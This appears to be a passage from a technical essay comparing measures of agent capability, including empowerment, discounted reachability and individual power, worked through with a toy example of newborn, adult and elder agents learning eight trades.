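The newborn's lead also depends on how often beginners succeed by luck. If an untrained attempt fails with probability q, the newborn's undiscounted total is 8 − 8q¹⁰ and the adult's is 8 − 7q⁶. These are equal when q⁴ = 7/8, a success rate of about 3.3% per attempt. Below that rate, the adult leads even with no discount. At 1%, the totals are 0.76 for the newborn, 1.41 for the adult and 2.12 for the elder. For crafts where a beginner practically never succeeds by accident, such as surgery, the snapshot of present behaviour ranks the three agents by skill.

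Counting every piece of work instead of only the first also favours skill. Summed over the eight goals, the expected number of pieces for an agent that never trains is 4.0 as a newborn, 8.1 as an adult and 4.6 as an elder. One lucky success in ten attempts is enough when the goal is to build a single table, but it adds little when the goal is to build as many as possible. The adult has the highest total because it has both a trade and time to practise it.

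Counting every piece gives the newborn its largest lead, 48 to 20, when agents train as well as they can, but it puts the adult ahead by two to one when they never train. So for this kind of goal, the ranking depends almost entirely on the training assumed in the policy function.

### What should the policy function include?

One choice is to freeze the agent and ask what it would do for each goal if it learned nothing more. This suits someone who needs work done now, but it describes few real agents. In the small world from the appendix, an untrained agent with a frozen policy scores 0.50. If it may first spend time in the simulator, it will soon find the three common endings, and a policy function that includes this learning would give the same agent in the same situation about 0.75.

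At the other extreme, the function could assume that the agent learns whatever would best serve its goal. In the eight-trades example, the newborn and the adult then tie again at 8 each, as they do without discounting.

A realistic function has to predict how much the agent would learn. Suppose an adult that has learned one trade will sometimes train for another when it needs to, and the newborn never trains. If the adult trains with probability t, its undiscounted total is 2.85 + 5.15t, which exceeds the newborn's 3.21 once t is above about 7%. But if both were equally likely to train, the newborn would stay ahead unless both were certain to train. So over a whole life, the adult's advantage may come more from knowing how to learn a trade than from the trade it already knows.

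What a human infant will learn depends on other people. An infant with parents and a school will probably learn to read, while one left alone would not survive. To include future learning in the policy function, we have to assume a particular upbringing, and some of what we then credit to the infant is the work of adults.

The formal definition allows only policies that choose an action from the current state, with no separate memory, so a modeller who wants to include learning has to put the agent's memory into the state. Suppose a newborn in the world with twenty cuts can tell when a cut has failed. If the state records the failed cuts, the newborn can try a new one each time and has a 50% chance of finding the right one in ten attempts. If the state doesn't record them, the newborn chooses among all twenty every time and has a 40% chance.

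Turner has used a similar function to ask whether an AI system gets in people's way. The function takes a goal and returns the plan a person would actually follow. The system is "non-obstructive" for a set of goals if switching it on leaves the person able to do at least as well at each of them, over a period such as a year. Whether a system qualifies also depends on how capable the people are, since one that would defeat ordinary people's plans might not be much of an obstacle to far more capable people.

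One critic objected that such a test is reliable only if its assumptions about human competence are accurate. If it overestimates what people can do, it may approve a system whose effects are harmless only to people who make no serious mistakes. Turner replied that the definition was a way of thinking about real people's abilities, not a rule for a machine to follow. That answers the objection to the definition, but anyone calculating a score would still have to estimate those abilities.

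The critic also suggested comparing the system with a case in which it is off but people know everything it knows. Suppose an AI system knows which of the twenty cuts holds but doesn't tell anyone. A newborn that guesses at random has a 40% chance of building a table in its lifetime whether the system is on or off, so the system hasn't obstructed the newborn by Turner's definition. It has by the critic's standard, because a newborn that knew the right cut would be certain to succeed.

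## Does empowerment give credit for skill?

Reachability and attainable utility both need a set of goals to score an agent against. Empowerment uses no goals and measures how much an agent's choice of actions affects what happens later. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a drive that an animal or a robot could follow when it has no particular task. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain the idea behind it by pointing out that people who save money, stay healthy or try to lead a gang all gain control over their surroundings. They also quote a rule from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices".

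In a world without chance, empowerment is another count of options. When chance plays a part, empowerment gives less weight to actions with unreliable results, so it can rise when an agent gets better at what it does.

### Information and channel capacity

Empowerment comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty of a result, called its entropy, is

H = −(the sum over possible results of p · log₂ p)

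where p is the probability of each result. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, a fair eight-sided die has 3, and a certain result has none. The mutual information between an action A and a later result S is the uncertainty about S that disappears when one learns A:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Suppose a visitor either presses a doorbell or doesn't, with equal probability. If the bell works, someone indoors can tell what the visitor did, and the mutual information between pressing and ringing is 1 bit. Now suppose a loose wire makes the bell ring on only half of the presses, and never without a press. It then rings a quarter of the time, so there are 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether it rings. Once we know whether the visitor pressed, the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit if they did and zero if they didn't, which averages 0.5 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.31 bits.

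This figure depends on how often the visitor presses. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any frequency of pressing can produce. For the faulty bell it is 0.32 bits, which the visitor achieves by pressing two times in five.

Empowerment treats the world as a channel of this kind, from what an agent does to what it finds afterwards. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from a series of the agent's actions to what its sensors register later. If the agent can observe the whole state, its n-step empowerment in state s is

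Eₙ(s) = max over p of I(A₁ … Aₙ; Sₙ)

where p is a probability distribution over sequences of n actions, and Sₙ is the state after n steps. In this original version, the agent picks the whole sequence in advance and doesn't react to anything on the way. The maximum covers every way of choosing the actions, including ways the agent would never choose. As Salge and colleagues put it, the calculation concerns how the agent could affect the world, and the agent need not act on any of it.

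### A count of reachable states

Suppose that each action has only one possible result. The starting state and the sequence of actions then determine the final state, so H(Sₙ | A) is zero and the mutual information is simply H(Sₙ). The entropy of a result with k possible values is at most log₂ k, and it reaches that limit when all k are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by taking one sequence that leads to each reachable state and choosing evenly among those sequences. Therefore

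Eₙ(s) = log₂(number of states the agent can reach in n steps)

On Harris's three-by-three grid, an agent in the corner can reach six cells in two steps, so its two-step empowerment is 2.58 bits. An agent in the centre can reach all nine, so it has 3.17 bits. Over four steps, both have 3.17 bits because each can reach every cell.

In the eight-trades example, training always works, so the same formula applies if the outcome is the combination of trades an agent has mastered by the time it dies. The newborn can end with any of 37 combinations, the adult with any of eight, and the elder with only one. Their empowerment over the rest of their lives is therefore 5.21, 3 and 0 bits. This version of empowerment ranks them as the commenter on Harris's post would, with the newborn first.

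### What noise changes

If actions can fail, the logarithm of the count is only an upper limit on the capacity. Two actions with overlapping results are hard to tell apart by their results, so they add less capacity than two actions with separate results. There is usually no simple formula for the capacity, but the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds it by adjusting the frequencies of the action sequences until no change would help. The algorithm becomes impractical for long windows because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the window's length.

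A skill that makes actions more reliable should therefore raise empowerment even if it adds no new actions. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, computes an example in which an agent moves left or right around a ring and sometimes slips. The agent has one of three skill levels and slips less at higher levels. The moves are the same at every level and cost nothing, and the outcome is the agent's position after two steps. Median empowerment is 0.73 bits at the lowest level, 1.00 at the middle level and 1.34 at the highest. Since 2^1.34 is about 2.5, the most skilled agent has as much control as one that could choose reliably among 2.5 positions, compared with about 1.7 for the least skilled.

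The direction of this result follows from Tsiokos's definition of skill as less slipping. But it is a clear case of skill stored in the state, because the skill variable changes the transition rule. Even a perfect decision-maker would slip more often at the lowest skill level.

Tsiokos also warns that a system with only one possible action has zero empowerment, however much it moves, and that if a modeller mistakes an outside schedule for the agent's own choice, the calculation can give 1 bit of empowerment when the agent has no control. For example, a baby in a pram travels all over town without choosing where to go, and a model that treated the parent's turns as the baby's actions would give the baby a high score.

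### The eight trades

In the eight-trades example, let the outcome be the first goal the agent completes within the window, or "none" if it completes no goal. There are nine possible outcomes, so an agent's empowerment can be at most log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

Over a window of one step, the newborn does best by choosing one of the eight goals at random, with equal probability, and attempting it. It fails 95% of the time, and a failure gives no information about which goal it attempted. The other 5% of the time it succeeds, which identifies one goal out of eight and so gives 3 bits. Its empowerment is therefore 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 bits.

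The adult can also decide whether there will be a table. Suppose it attempts a table with probability q and otherwise attempts one of the other seven goals, chosen evenly. The mutual information is

H(q) + (1−q) · 0.05 · log₂ 7

where H(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no result with probability q. The first term is the information about whether a table appears, and the second comes from the rare successes in the other trades. The sum is highest when q is about 0.48, at 1.07 bits.

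The same method gives a formula for any agent that has mastered m of the eight trades, as long as at least one remains:

one-step empowerment = log₂(m + (8−m)^0.05)

Each mastered trade adds 1 inside the logarithm, and all the unmastered trades together add about 1.1. The elder's empowerment is therefore log₂(2 + 6^0.05) = log₂ 3.09, or 1.63 bits.

In a window of five steps, the newborn can train in any trade and succeed on the fifth step, or only train and complete no goal. It can bring about each of the nine outcomes for certain, so its empowerment is the maximum, 3.17 bits, as is the adult's. The elder, with two steps left, can complete either of its own two goals for certain and has a 9.75% chance of completing any one of the other six. Its empowerment is log₂(2 + 6^0.0975) = log₂ 3.19, or 1.67 bits.

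| Window | Newborn | Adult | Elder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.15 | 1.07 | 1.63 |
| 5 steps | 3.17 | 3.17 | 1.67 |

With four steps, the newborn still has only 0.56 bits of empowerment, less than the elder. The order changes abruptly once the window is long enough for training, as it does for reachability under a deadline. A newborn with five steps has the same empowerment as an agent that has already mastered all eight trades and has one step.

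Windows longer than five steps add nothing to the newborn's score, because the outcome records only the first goal. The modeller has to decide which features of the future count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in its definition of empowerment, as a "sensor" that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control. Over their remaining lives, the newborn and the adult tie if the outcome is the first goal, but the newborn is 2.21 bits ahead if it is the final combination of trades.

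### Choosing when to look

An early version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* objects that the length of the window, n, is arbitrary and unrelated to how much the agent cares about the future, and that empowerment can depend on whether n is odd or even. Suppose an agent in a hall must go to one of two side rooms, and must return to the hall from either. Its empowerment in the hall is 1 bit when n is odd, because it ends in the room it chose, and zero when n is even, because it ends back in the hall whatever it did. The value keeps alternating as n grows, so it never converges to a long-run empowerment.

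*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that avoids both problems. Before each step, an observer looks at the world with probability 1−γ and otherwise waits. Empowerment measures how much the agent can influence what the observer sees. The discount factor γ sets the timescale, as it does for POWER, and the alternation disappears because the observer may look after an odd or an even number of steps. In the hall with two side rooms, the agent has γ/(1+γ) bits of empowerment, which is 0.47 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 0.5 as γ approaches 1.

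Ji and colleagues also let the agent react to events. The input to the channel becomes a choice among policies, each of which responds to the state as it changes, instead of a fixed list of actions. This closed-loop version matters when there is noise along the way, because a cyclist who can steer has more control over where the bicycle ends up than one who has to plan every turn of the handlebars before setting off.

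An outcome that takes N steps to bring about is in place when the observer looks with probability γ^N. Assuming that the first completed goal stays on record after the agent dies, the closed-loop, discounted values for the eight-trades example are:

| Discount factor | Newborn | Adult | Elder |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.77 | 1.94 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

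At γ = 0.9, the newborn can attain any of the eight goals with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so its empowerment is 0.59 × 3 = 1.77 bits. The adult's is higher because it needs only one step for a table. At each of these discount factors, the three agents rank in the same order as they did for reachability. This is expected, since both measures now depend on how soon and how reliably the agent can attain each goal.

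The appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* raises a further objection, which discounting doesn't answer. Suppose there are two buildings, and in each an agent chooses one of two rooms for the morning, then spends the rest of its time in one of two others. In the first building, the morning room determines the later room, while in the second the agent can choose again. The second building offers more control, because an agent with a favourite morning room and a favourite later room can always have both. But in both buildings the agent could be in either of two rooms at any moment, so its empowerment is 1 bit for every window. Its discounted empowerment is also the same in both, at 0.9 bits for γ = 0.9.

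The appendix suggests measuring the information that actions carry into the whole sequence of states, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that later researchers have generalised empowerment in this way. By this measure, the first building gives 1 bit and the second gives 2. In the eight-trades example, however, the measure can give the original counts of open futures again. If the record of a life shows which action the agent took at every step, each step carries 4 bits whether or not the action succeeds, so the newborn has 40 bits, the adult 24 and the elder 8.

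### Potential and effective empowerment

All these values assume that the agent acts in the best possible way. This assumption doesn't affect the ranking when skill is part of the state. But in the version with twenty cuts, skill is part of the policy. The newborn, adult and elder can then each bring about any of the nine outcomes in one step, so all three have 3.17 bits. Similarly, the owner of a bicycle lock and a stranger both have 1 bit of control over whether it opens.

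Philippe Capdepuy distinguished potential empowerment from actualised empowerment in a 2011 doctoral thesis. Potential empowerment is the channel capacity, the most influence any set of policies could have from a given state. Actualised empowerment is the influence that one particular set of policies does have. Ji and colleagues call this effective empowerment and illustrate the difference with a hiker. The top of a mountain has high potential empowerment because many trails lead down from it. A hiker who knows the trails and can take any of them has high effective empowerment there.

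To compute effective empowerment, list the skills an agent has, where a skill is a policy it can carry out from start to finish. Pick one at random with equal probability, let the agent carry it out, and measure the mutual information between the skill and the result. The calculation doesn't look for better skills. For the version with twenty cuts, take eight skills, each of which is the agent's own way of attempting one goal, and a window of one step:

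| Agent | Potential empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 3.17 | 0.15 |
| Adult | 3.17 | 0.67 |
| Elder | 3.17 | 1.16 |
| Master of all eight trades | 3.17 | 3.00 |

Effective empowerment rises with each trade the agent learns, even though its body and surroundings have not changed. The owner of the lock has two skills, opening it and leaving it shut, which give 1 bit of effective empowerment. A stranger with a single try has about 0.00005 bits. Unlike the entropy of an agent's behaviour, effective empowerment counts variety only when it changes the result.

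The adult's 0.67 bits is lower than the 1.07 it had when skill was part of the state, because it now attempts a table only one time in eight. Ji and colleagues prove that choosing evenly does not reduce the number of bits when the labels for skills form a continuous range, since an agent could give nearly half of the range to carpentry. With a short fixed list of labels, choosing evenly can reduce it. Their example has the same probabilities as the faulty doorbell, where pressing half the time gives 0.31 bits and the best frequency gives 0.32.

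The potential version can also take some knowledge into account, depending on what the ideal decision-maker is allowed to know. Salge and colleagues describe "context-free" empowerment, which applies when an agent has no idea what state the world is in. If the stranger's calculation averages over all 10,000 codes the lock might have, every setting is equally unlikely to open it, and the capacity is again about 0.00005 bits.

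Effective empowerment measures whether an agent's skills have different results but, unlike policy-limited POWER, not whether those are the results the agent intends. The traveller who has the two hotel addresses the wrong way round scored below a coin-tosser on policy-limited POWER, but has a full bit of effective empowerment because the choice of address determines the hotel. An observer could use that control by swapping the labels, and so could the traveller after finding out about the mistake. Until then, the traveller will always go to the wrong hotel.

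### Empowerment and success at other goals

Salge, Glackin and Polani proposed in an earlier survey that seeking empowerment should help an agent with a wide range of goals. If they are right, a measure defined without goals could still track capability. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves part of this claim and shows where it fails.

One theorem concerns position. Each policy an agent could follow from a state gives a distribution over what the observer will see. Suppose a forecaster, who doesn't know which policy the agent will follow, has to announce a single forecast q for all of them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) measures how many extra bits of surprise the forecaster suffers when the true distribution is p. The theorem states that

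potential empowerment = min over q of max over p of D(p‖q)

A state therefore has high potential empowerment if even the best forecast is poor for some policy. Ji and colleagues describe such a state as the centre of a large region of reachable futures, with q at the centre and the best skills all equally far from it. This centre need not be the physical middle. In one of their grids, a key at the top of a hallway opens areas that are otherwise closed, and an agent seeking potential empowerment fetches the key before going to the middle of the room. The key, like muscle strength or savings, is part of the state, so potential empowerment gives full credit for acquiring it.

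A second result expresses empowerment in terms of an agent that keeps trying until it gets a particular result. Mutual information equals the average fall in the logarithm of the expected number of tries when the agent commits to one skill instead of picking skills at random. A newborn that attempts a random goal each time needs 160 tries on average to get a table, but only 20 if it sticks to carpentry. This eightfold reduction is worth 3 bits, but it applies only to the 5% of tries that succeed, so the average is again 0.15 bits. Committing matters most at a bottleneck, such as a doorway between two rooms, where going left and going right lead to different places. In a grid whose only door was in a corner, empowerment was highest near the middle of each room at γ = 0.5 and in the doorway at γ = 0.95.

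The theorem about goals draws an independent reward for every state from a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance equal to the number of states. The agent sees the rewards and picks whichever of its skills suits them best. Its average reward J is then at least

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

where I is the mutual information between skills and results, in units of about 1.44 bits. That guarantees roughly a third of a unit of reward per bit. The guarantee applies to any set of skills, and the agent learns nothing new after seeing the rewards. So it supports effective empowerment as a measure of what an agent can do with the skills it has.

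But this is only a minimum, and an agent with more bits can still do worse. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which an agent can reliably reach either of two places with one from which it can aim at three but sometimes misses. Suppose that, in the second state, the agent hits its target 80% of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other two places with equal probability. Its empowerment is then 0.66 bits, compared with 1 bit in the first state. But if each place's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 0.675 in the second state and only 0.667 in the first, because having a third place to choose from adds more reward than the misses take away. Empowerment therefore penalises unreliability more than an agent that wants reward would.

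The gap has no limit when states are continuous and nearby states have similar rewards. An agent that could place a chisel mark at any of a million distinguishable points within a millimetre would have about 20 bits of empowerment, but all its marks would be worth nearly the same. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can also be arbitrarily large, while the agent gains almost nothing from it, when some features of the world matter more than others. The agent may have a great deal of control over features that hardly matter, such as switches that aren't connected to anything.

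### Counting the skills an agent can execute

Until recently, researchers could compute empowerment only in small worlds. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates it in large ones from the skills an agent has learned. Its method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains two policies together. The first, the skill policy, acts on a randomly chosen label. A classifier then predicts the label from the state where the skill started and a state it later reached. The skill policy is rewarded when the prediction is correct, so it learns behaviours with recognisably different results. The classifier's average success from a given starting state provides a lower bound on that state's potential empowerment. The second policy's reward is this estimate, so it learns to go to states from which many skills work.

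They tested SEE in a fast version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft with 17 actions and 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. In each run, the second policy acted for 100 steps, then a single skill took over for up to 900. After a billion training steps without any reward from the game, the agents unlocked seven or eight achievements per run. The best earlier method of exploring without outside rewards unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The SEE agents gathered materials, built a crafting table and made tools with it. Some walled themselves in with plants and tables when enemies appeared at night. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

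In these experiments, the estimate rose during a run as the agent collected materials and tools, and fell as it used them. The paper describes this as accumulating empowerment and then spending it. An agent that has turned its wood into a table has one fewer option, even though it has put the wood to use.

The estimate also rose during training, along with the number of achievements. It rose both because the agent learned to reach better states and because it learned to do more from any given state. True potential empowerment would rise only for the first reason, because the set of all possible policies doesn't grow when an agent learns. The estimate falls short of the true value by whatever the agent hasn't yet learned to do. This shortfall is an error if we want the potential empowerment of a state, but it is what we want to measure when comparing a beginner with an expert, because it shrinks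 as skill grows.

The choice of outcome also mattered here. In Crafter, the classifier's only input was the agent's inventory. If the input had also included health and hunger, the agent could have increased its score by learning to starve itself to different degrees. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. When the outcome was the robot's whole state, the robot learned to stand in the middle of the arena. When the outcome was the ball's position, the robot learned to go to the ball and kick it in different directions.

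A higher empowerment estimate didn't always mean a more capable agent. With a more flexible classifier, the robot in the whole-state test scored higher but moved around less and ended up further from the centre, because the classifier could tell skills apart by tiny differences in posture. Ji and colleagues had to add noise to the classifier's input so that a skill counted only if its effect was large enough to detect through the noise. In Crafter, one variant of the skill reward produced more than nine achievements, the most of any version, but its score was no longer a lower bound on empowerment.

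## Should many unlikely goals count for more than a few sure ones?

Unlike empowerment, a measure of capability needs a list of goals, because capability is how well an agent would attain a range of goals. It also needs a rule for adding up the agent's chances of attaining them. The simplest rule is to count the options and give each the same weight. Economists who study freedom of choice have derived this rule from assumptions that sound reasonable.

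### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked which of two sets of options offers more freedom to a person who will pick exactly one option. They proposed three axioms:

- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them gives the person a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
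- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it again, doesn't change how the sets compare.

They proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it ranks sets by the number of options they contain.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the options are four jobs. An offer of baking alone ties with an offer of carpentry alone. If we add tailoring to both, baking and tailoring tie with carpentry and tailoring. By the same reasoning, carpentry and tailoring tie with carpentry and smithing. So any two pairs of jobs tie, and repeating the argument shows that all sets of the same size do. Since two jobs beat one, adding the same jobs to both sides shows that three beat two and four beat three.

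Under these axioms, the newborn in the eight-trades example has more freedom than the adult, because the newborn can finish life with any of 37 combinations of trades and the adult with any of eight combinations. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle".

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxes the axioms to find which matters most. If adding a second option only has to leave a set no worse, two rankings are possible, one that counts options and one that treats all sets as equal. If removing an option that both sets share may also change how they compare, the possible rankings count options only up to some limit, such as five. None of these rankings depends on what the options are. Foster concludes that the key axiom is the one that makes all single-option sets equal.

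### Options that nobody wants

Amartya Sen replied to the theorem in the same issue of the journal, in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*. He objected that freedom depends on what the options are worth to the person, so three options that a person dreads offer less freedom than three that the person would love.

The objection applies to the newborn's lead. One of its 37 combinations is dying without a trade. If we count action sequences instead, the newborn never completes the training for any trade in about 98% of its 1.1 trillion sequences.

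Later economists tried to count only options that somebody might want. Jones and Sugden considered a rule under which a new option adds freedom only if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything already in the set (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001, *Ranking Sets of Objects*). They proved that this rule is incompatible with treating all single-option sets as equal. Suppose every reasonable person prefers fresh bread to mouldy bread. Adding a fresh loaf to a mouldy one increases freedom, so the two loaves together offer more freedom than the mouldy loaf alone. But they offer only as much as the fresh loaf alone, because adding a mouldy loaf to a fresh one doesn't increase freedom. The fresh loaf alone must therefore offer more freedom than the mouldy loaf alone.

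Kenneth Arrow proposed a different solution, which Foster describes: assign a probability to each utility function the person might turn out to have, find the best option under each, and average the utilities of those options. For a single choice, this is essentially how POWER works. But this approach meets Sen's objection only if the probabilities reflect what people want. Foster notes that if every possible preference ordering is equally likely, Arrow's measure can reduce to counting again. POWER also reduces to counting when every room's reward is an independent draw from one distribution. An agent choosing among n rooms then scores n/(n+1), whether the rooms are libraries or prison cells.

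### From chances to individual power

All these rankings assume that a person who picks an option gets it. The newborn can pick carpentry, but it will probably fail. Heitzig and Potham start instead from the chance that a person would attain a goal g, given how that person would really behave while pursuing it. In state s, this chance is

C(s, g) = 1 if the goal is attained in s

C(s, g) = 0 if everything has ended without it

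C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)] otherwise

where s′ is the next state. The average depends on a model of the person's behaviour, which can include mistakes, habits and wrong expectations about other people.

The calculation works backwards from the end of life. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the elder, with two steps left, attempts a trade it never learned, with a 0.05 chance of success at each step. At the last step, the value is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. One step earlier, the elder either succeeds at once or can try again at the last step, so the value is 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.045), or about 0.083. Heitzig and Potham derive the general form from six axioms. The axioms don't determine the scale, so Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest one, a discounted probability.

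They then combine the chances into a single number, individual power:

I(s) = log₂(the sum over goals g of C(s, g)^ζ)

The exponent ζ determines how much sure goals count compared with unlikely ones. The formula follows from seven more axioms, which work together like this:

| Assumption | What it adds to the formula |
|---|---|
| Only the chances matter, not which goals they belong to; a better chance at any goal adds power; goals with equal chances in two states don't affect how the states compare; unattainable goals add nothing | Power depends on a sum of f(C), where f is the same increasing function for every goal |
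| Moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one adds power | f curves upwards |
| Discounting every chance by the same factor doesn't change which state ranks higher | f(C) is C^ζ, apart from a constant factor |
| Power in two unconnected situations adds up | The logarithm |

The second row is the reliability axiom, which requires the exponent ζ to be greater than 1. Suppose a person has a 50% chance at each of two goals. Moving all the chance to one goal makes it certain and the other impossible. Under the axiom, this change must increase power, so 1 must be greater than 2 × 0.5^ζ. The two sides are equal at ζ = 1, and the right side is smaller only when ζ is above 1.

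### The eight trades with different exponents

Suppose again that the three agents never train and that there is no discount, so the newborn has a 40% chance at every goal, while the adult is certain of one goal and the elder of two. These are the sums before taking the logarithm:

| Exponent ζ | Newborn | Adult | Elder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.59 |
| 1.2 | 2.67 | 2.42 | 2.37 |
| 1.5 | 2.03 | 1.95 | 2.18 |
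| 2 | 1.29 | 1.49 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.13 | 2.01 |

Summing the probabilities of attaining each goal ranks the newborn first and the elder last, while summing their squares reverses the order. Squaring reduces the newborn's probability of 0.4 to 0.16 but leaves a probability of 1 unchanged. As the exponent grows, each total approaches the number of goals the agent is sure to attain, which is zero for the newborn, one for the adult and two for the elder.

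The ranking depends on the exponent, whose exact value the axioms don't determine. The reliability axiom only requires it to be above 1, and at 1.2 the newborn still ranks ahead of the elder and the adult. The elder overtakes the adult at about 1.25 and the newborn at about 1.4, and the adult overtakes the newborn at about 1.64.

The exponent also matters only for uncertain goals. If the newborn and the adult trained whenever a goal required it, both would score 8 with any exponent.

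### Is reliability a fact about power?

Heitzig and Potham support the axiom by arguing that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes should count as more powerful than one who can only choose between two coin tosses. Suppose one toss leads to outcome A or B, and the other to C or D. The person choosing between tosses can aim for any of the four outcomes, with a 50% chance of getting it. The sum of the best achievable probabilities is 2 for both people, but the sum of their squares is 2 for the person with certain outcomes and 1 for the other. Empowerment is also the same for both, at 1 bit. Most people would probably agree that the person with certain outcomes has more control.

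But if someone will need one of the eight goals, chosen at random, the plain average is the right way to choose which agent to rely on. It gives the newborn a 40% chance of success over its lifetime, the adult 36% and the elder 32%. Squaring would lead this person to choose the elder, who is the least likely to succeed.

The squared sum counts each goal by the agent's chance of attaining it in both of two independent trials, rather than in one. A 40% chance therefore counts as 16%. This suits someone whose plans need the same thing to go right twice. People often want one result as a step towards another, which is a good reason to value reliability. But we could also add the larger plans to the list of goals and sum their chances without squaring, so squaring partly makes up for leaving those plans off the list.

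Heitzig and Potham prefer an exponent of ζ = 2 and argue for it from symmetry. Suppose there are eight possible outcomes. A person who can bring about any of them for certain has 3 bits of power. If the same outcome always occurs whatever the person does, power is zero. If all eight are equally likely whatever the person does, power is 3(1−ζ) bits. They interpret this last case as nature having all the power, and argue that its value should be as far below zero as the value for full control is above it. An exponent of 2 gives the required −3 bits, though the symmetry is a convention and doesn't provide evidence about people.

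They describe the exponent as one of the measure's "normative parameters". They favor concentrating a person's chances on a few goals, but they favor spreading power among people, so moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the combined total. Both preferences are value judgments rather than findings about power. A parent who wanted a child to have some chance at everything could reasonably prefer an exponent below 1, which would violate the reliability axiom.

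### When more options reduce power

An exponent above 1 also means that extra options can do harm, even if they are all worth having. Suppose each button on a panel leads to a different goal, and a person is nine times as likely to press the right button as any particular wrong one.

| Buttons | Chance of pressing the right one | Plain sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 3.0 | 2.25 |
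| 8 | 56% | 4.5 | 2.53 |
| 16 | 38% | 6.0 | 2.25 |

The plain sum keeps rising as the panel grows, but the sum of squares is highest with eight buttons. In general, if the right button is r times as likely as any particular wrong one, the best number of buttons is (r−1)/(ζ−1). The best panel is therefore larger for a person who makes fewer mistakes. For this reason, Heitzig and Potham expect an AI system that pursued their measure to limit the options it offers people, whereas one that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

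### Who writes the list of goals?

Because every goal on the list has equal weight, how a modeller divides up the goals can decide the ranking. Suppose the modeller replaces carpentry's one goal with eight, such as a table, a chair and a chest, all of which a trained carpenter can make for certain. With squares and no training, the adult carpenter's total rises from 1.49 to 8.49, while the total for an elder who knows baking and tailoring rises only from 2.06 to 2.12. The adult now has four times the elder's score, though neither has learned anything.

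Option counts have the same problem. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) describes one attempt by economists to solve it, a later rule by Pattanaik and Xu that sorts similar options into groups and counts the groups. The eight pieces of furniture might then count as one, but only if somebody first decides that they are similar.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals is open to mistakes and manipulation, and suggest treating every possible state as a goal instead. But in a world where each history leads to its own state, this largely amounts to counting open futures again. With no discount and sixteen reliable actions at every step, the three agents would again have about 40, 24 and 8 bits, and most of the newborn's goals would be futures that nobody wants.

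Individual power also counts goals that would come about anyway. Suppose the only two goals on the list are that the sun rises tomorrow and that the tide comes in. Both are certain, so a person has 1 bit of individual power even though they can't affect either.

### From goal attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. Imagine an observer who knows which goals a person might have, but not which one the person is pursuing. Goal revelation is the amount of information, in bits, that the observer gains about the goal by watching what happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

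floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

The lower bound applies when all the goals are equally likely and no two can be attained together. The observer can then guess that whichever goal comes about is the one the person wanted. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, so the events must carry information about the goal. Fano's inequality converts the rate of correct guesses into a minimum number of bits of this information.

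The second inequality holds because the goal affects events only through the person's actions, so events can't carry more information about the goal than about the actions. Empowerment comes last because it is the maximum over all ways of acting, including this person's.

The eight-trades example shows how far apart these quantities can be. Suppose the agents have one step, and an observer sees only which goal, if any, they complete. With an exponent of 1 and skill stored in the state, the values in bits are:

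| Agent | Floor | Goal revelation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Adult | 0.01 | 0.67 | 1.07 |
| Elder | 0.13 | 1.16 | 1.63 |
| Master of all eight trades | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.17 |

The table omits the information from the agents' actual actions because it equals goal revelation whenever agents don't choose their actions at random, as is the case here. The adult's floor is close to zero because its average success rate over the eight goals is only 17%, not much higher than the 12.5% an observer would get right by guessing blindly.

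The chain guarantees that people who can attain their goals have empowerment, but people can have a great deal of empowerment and still attain none of their goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues demonstrate this with a person who has three steps, four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person's only possible goals are to enter one of the rooms. A robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both. If it chooses the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each step. Eight choices at each of three steps give the person 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't achieve any of the goals.

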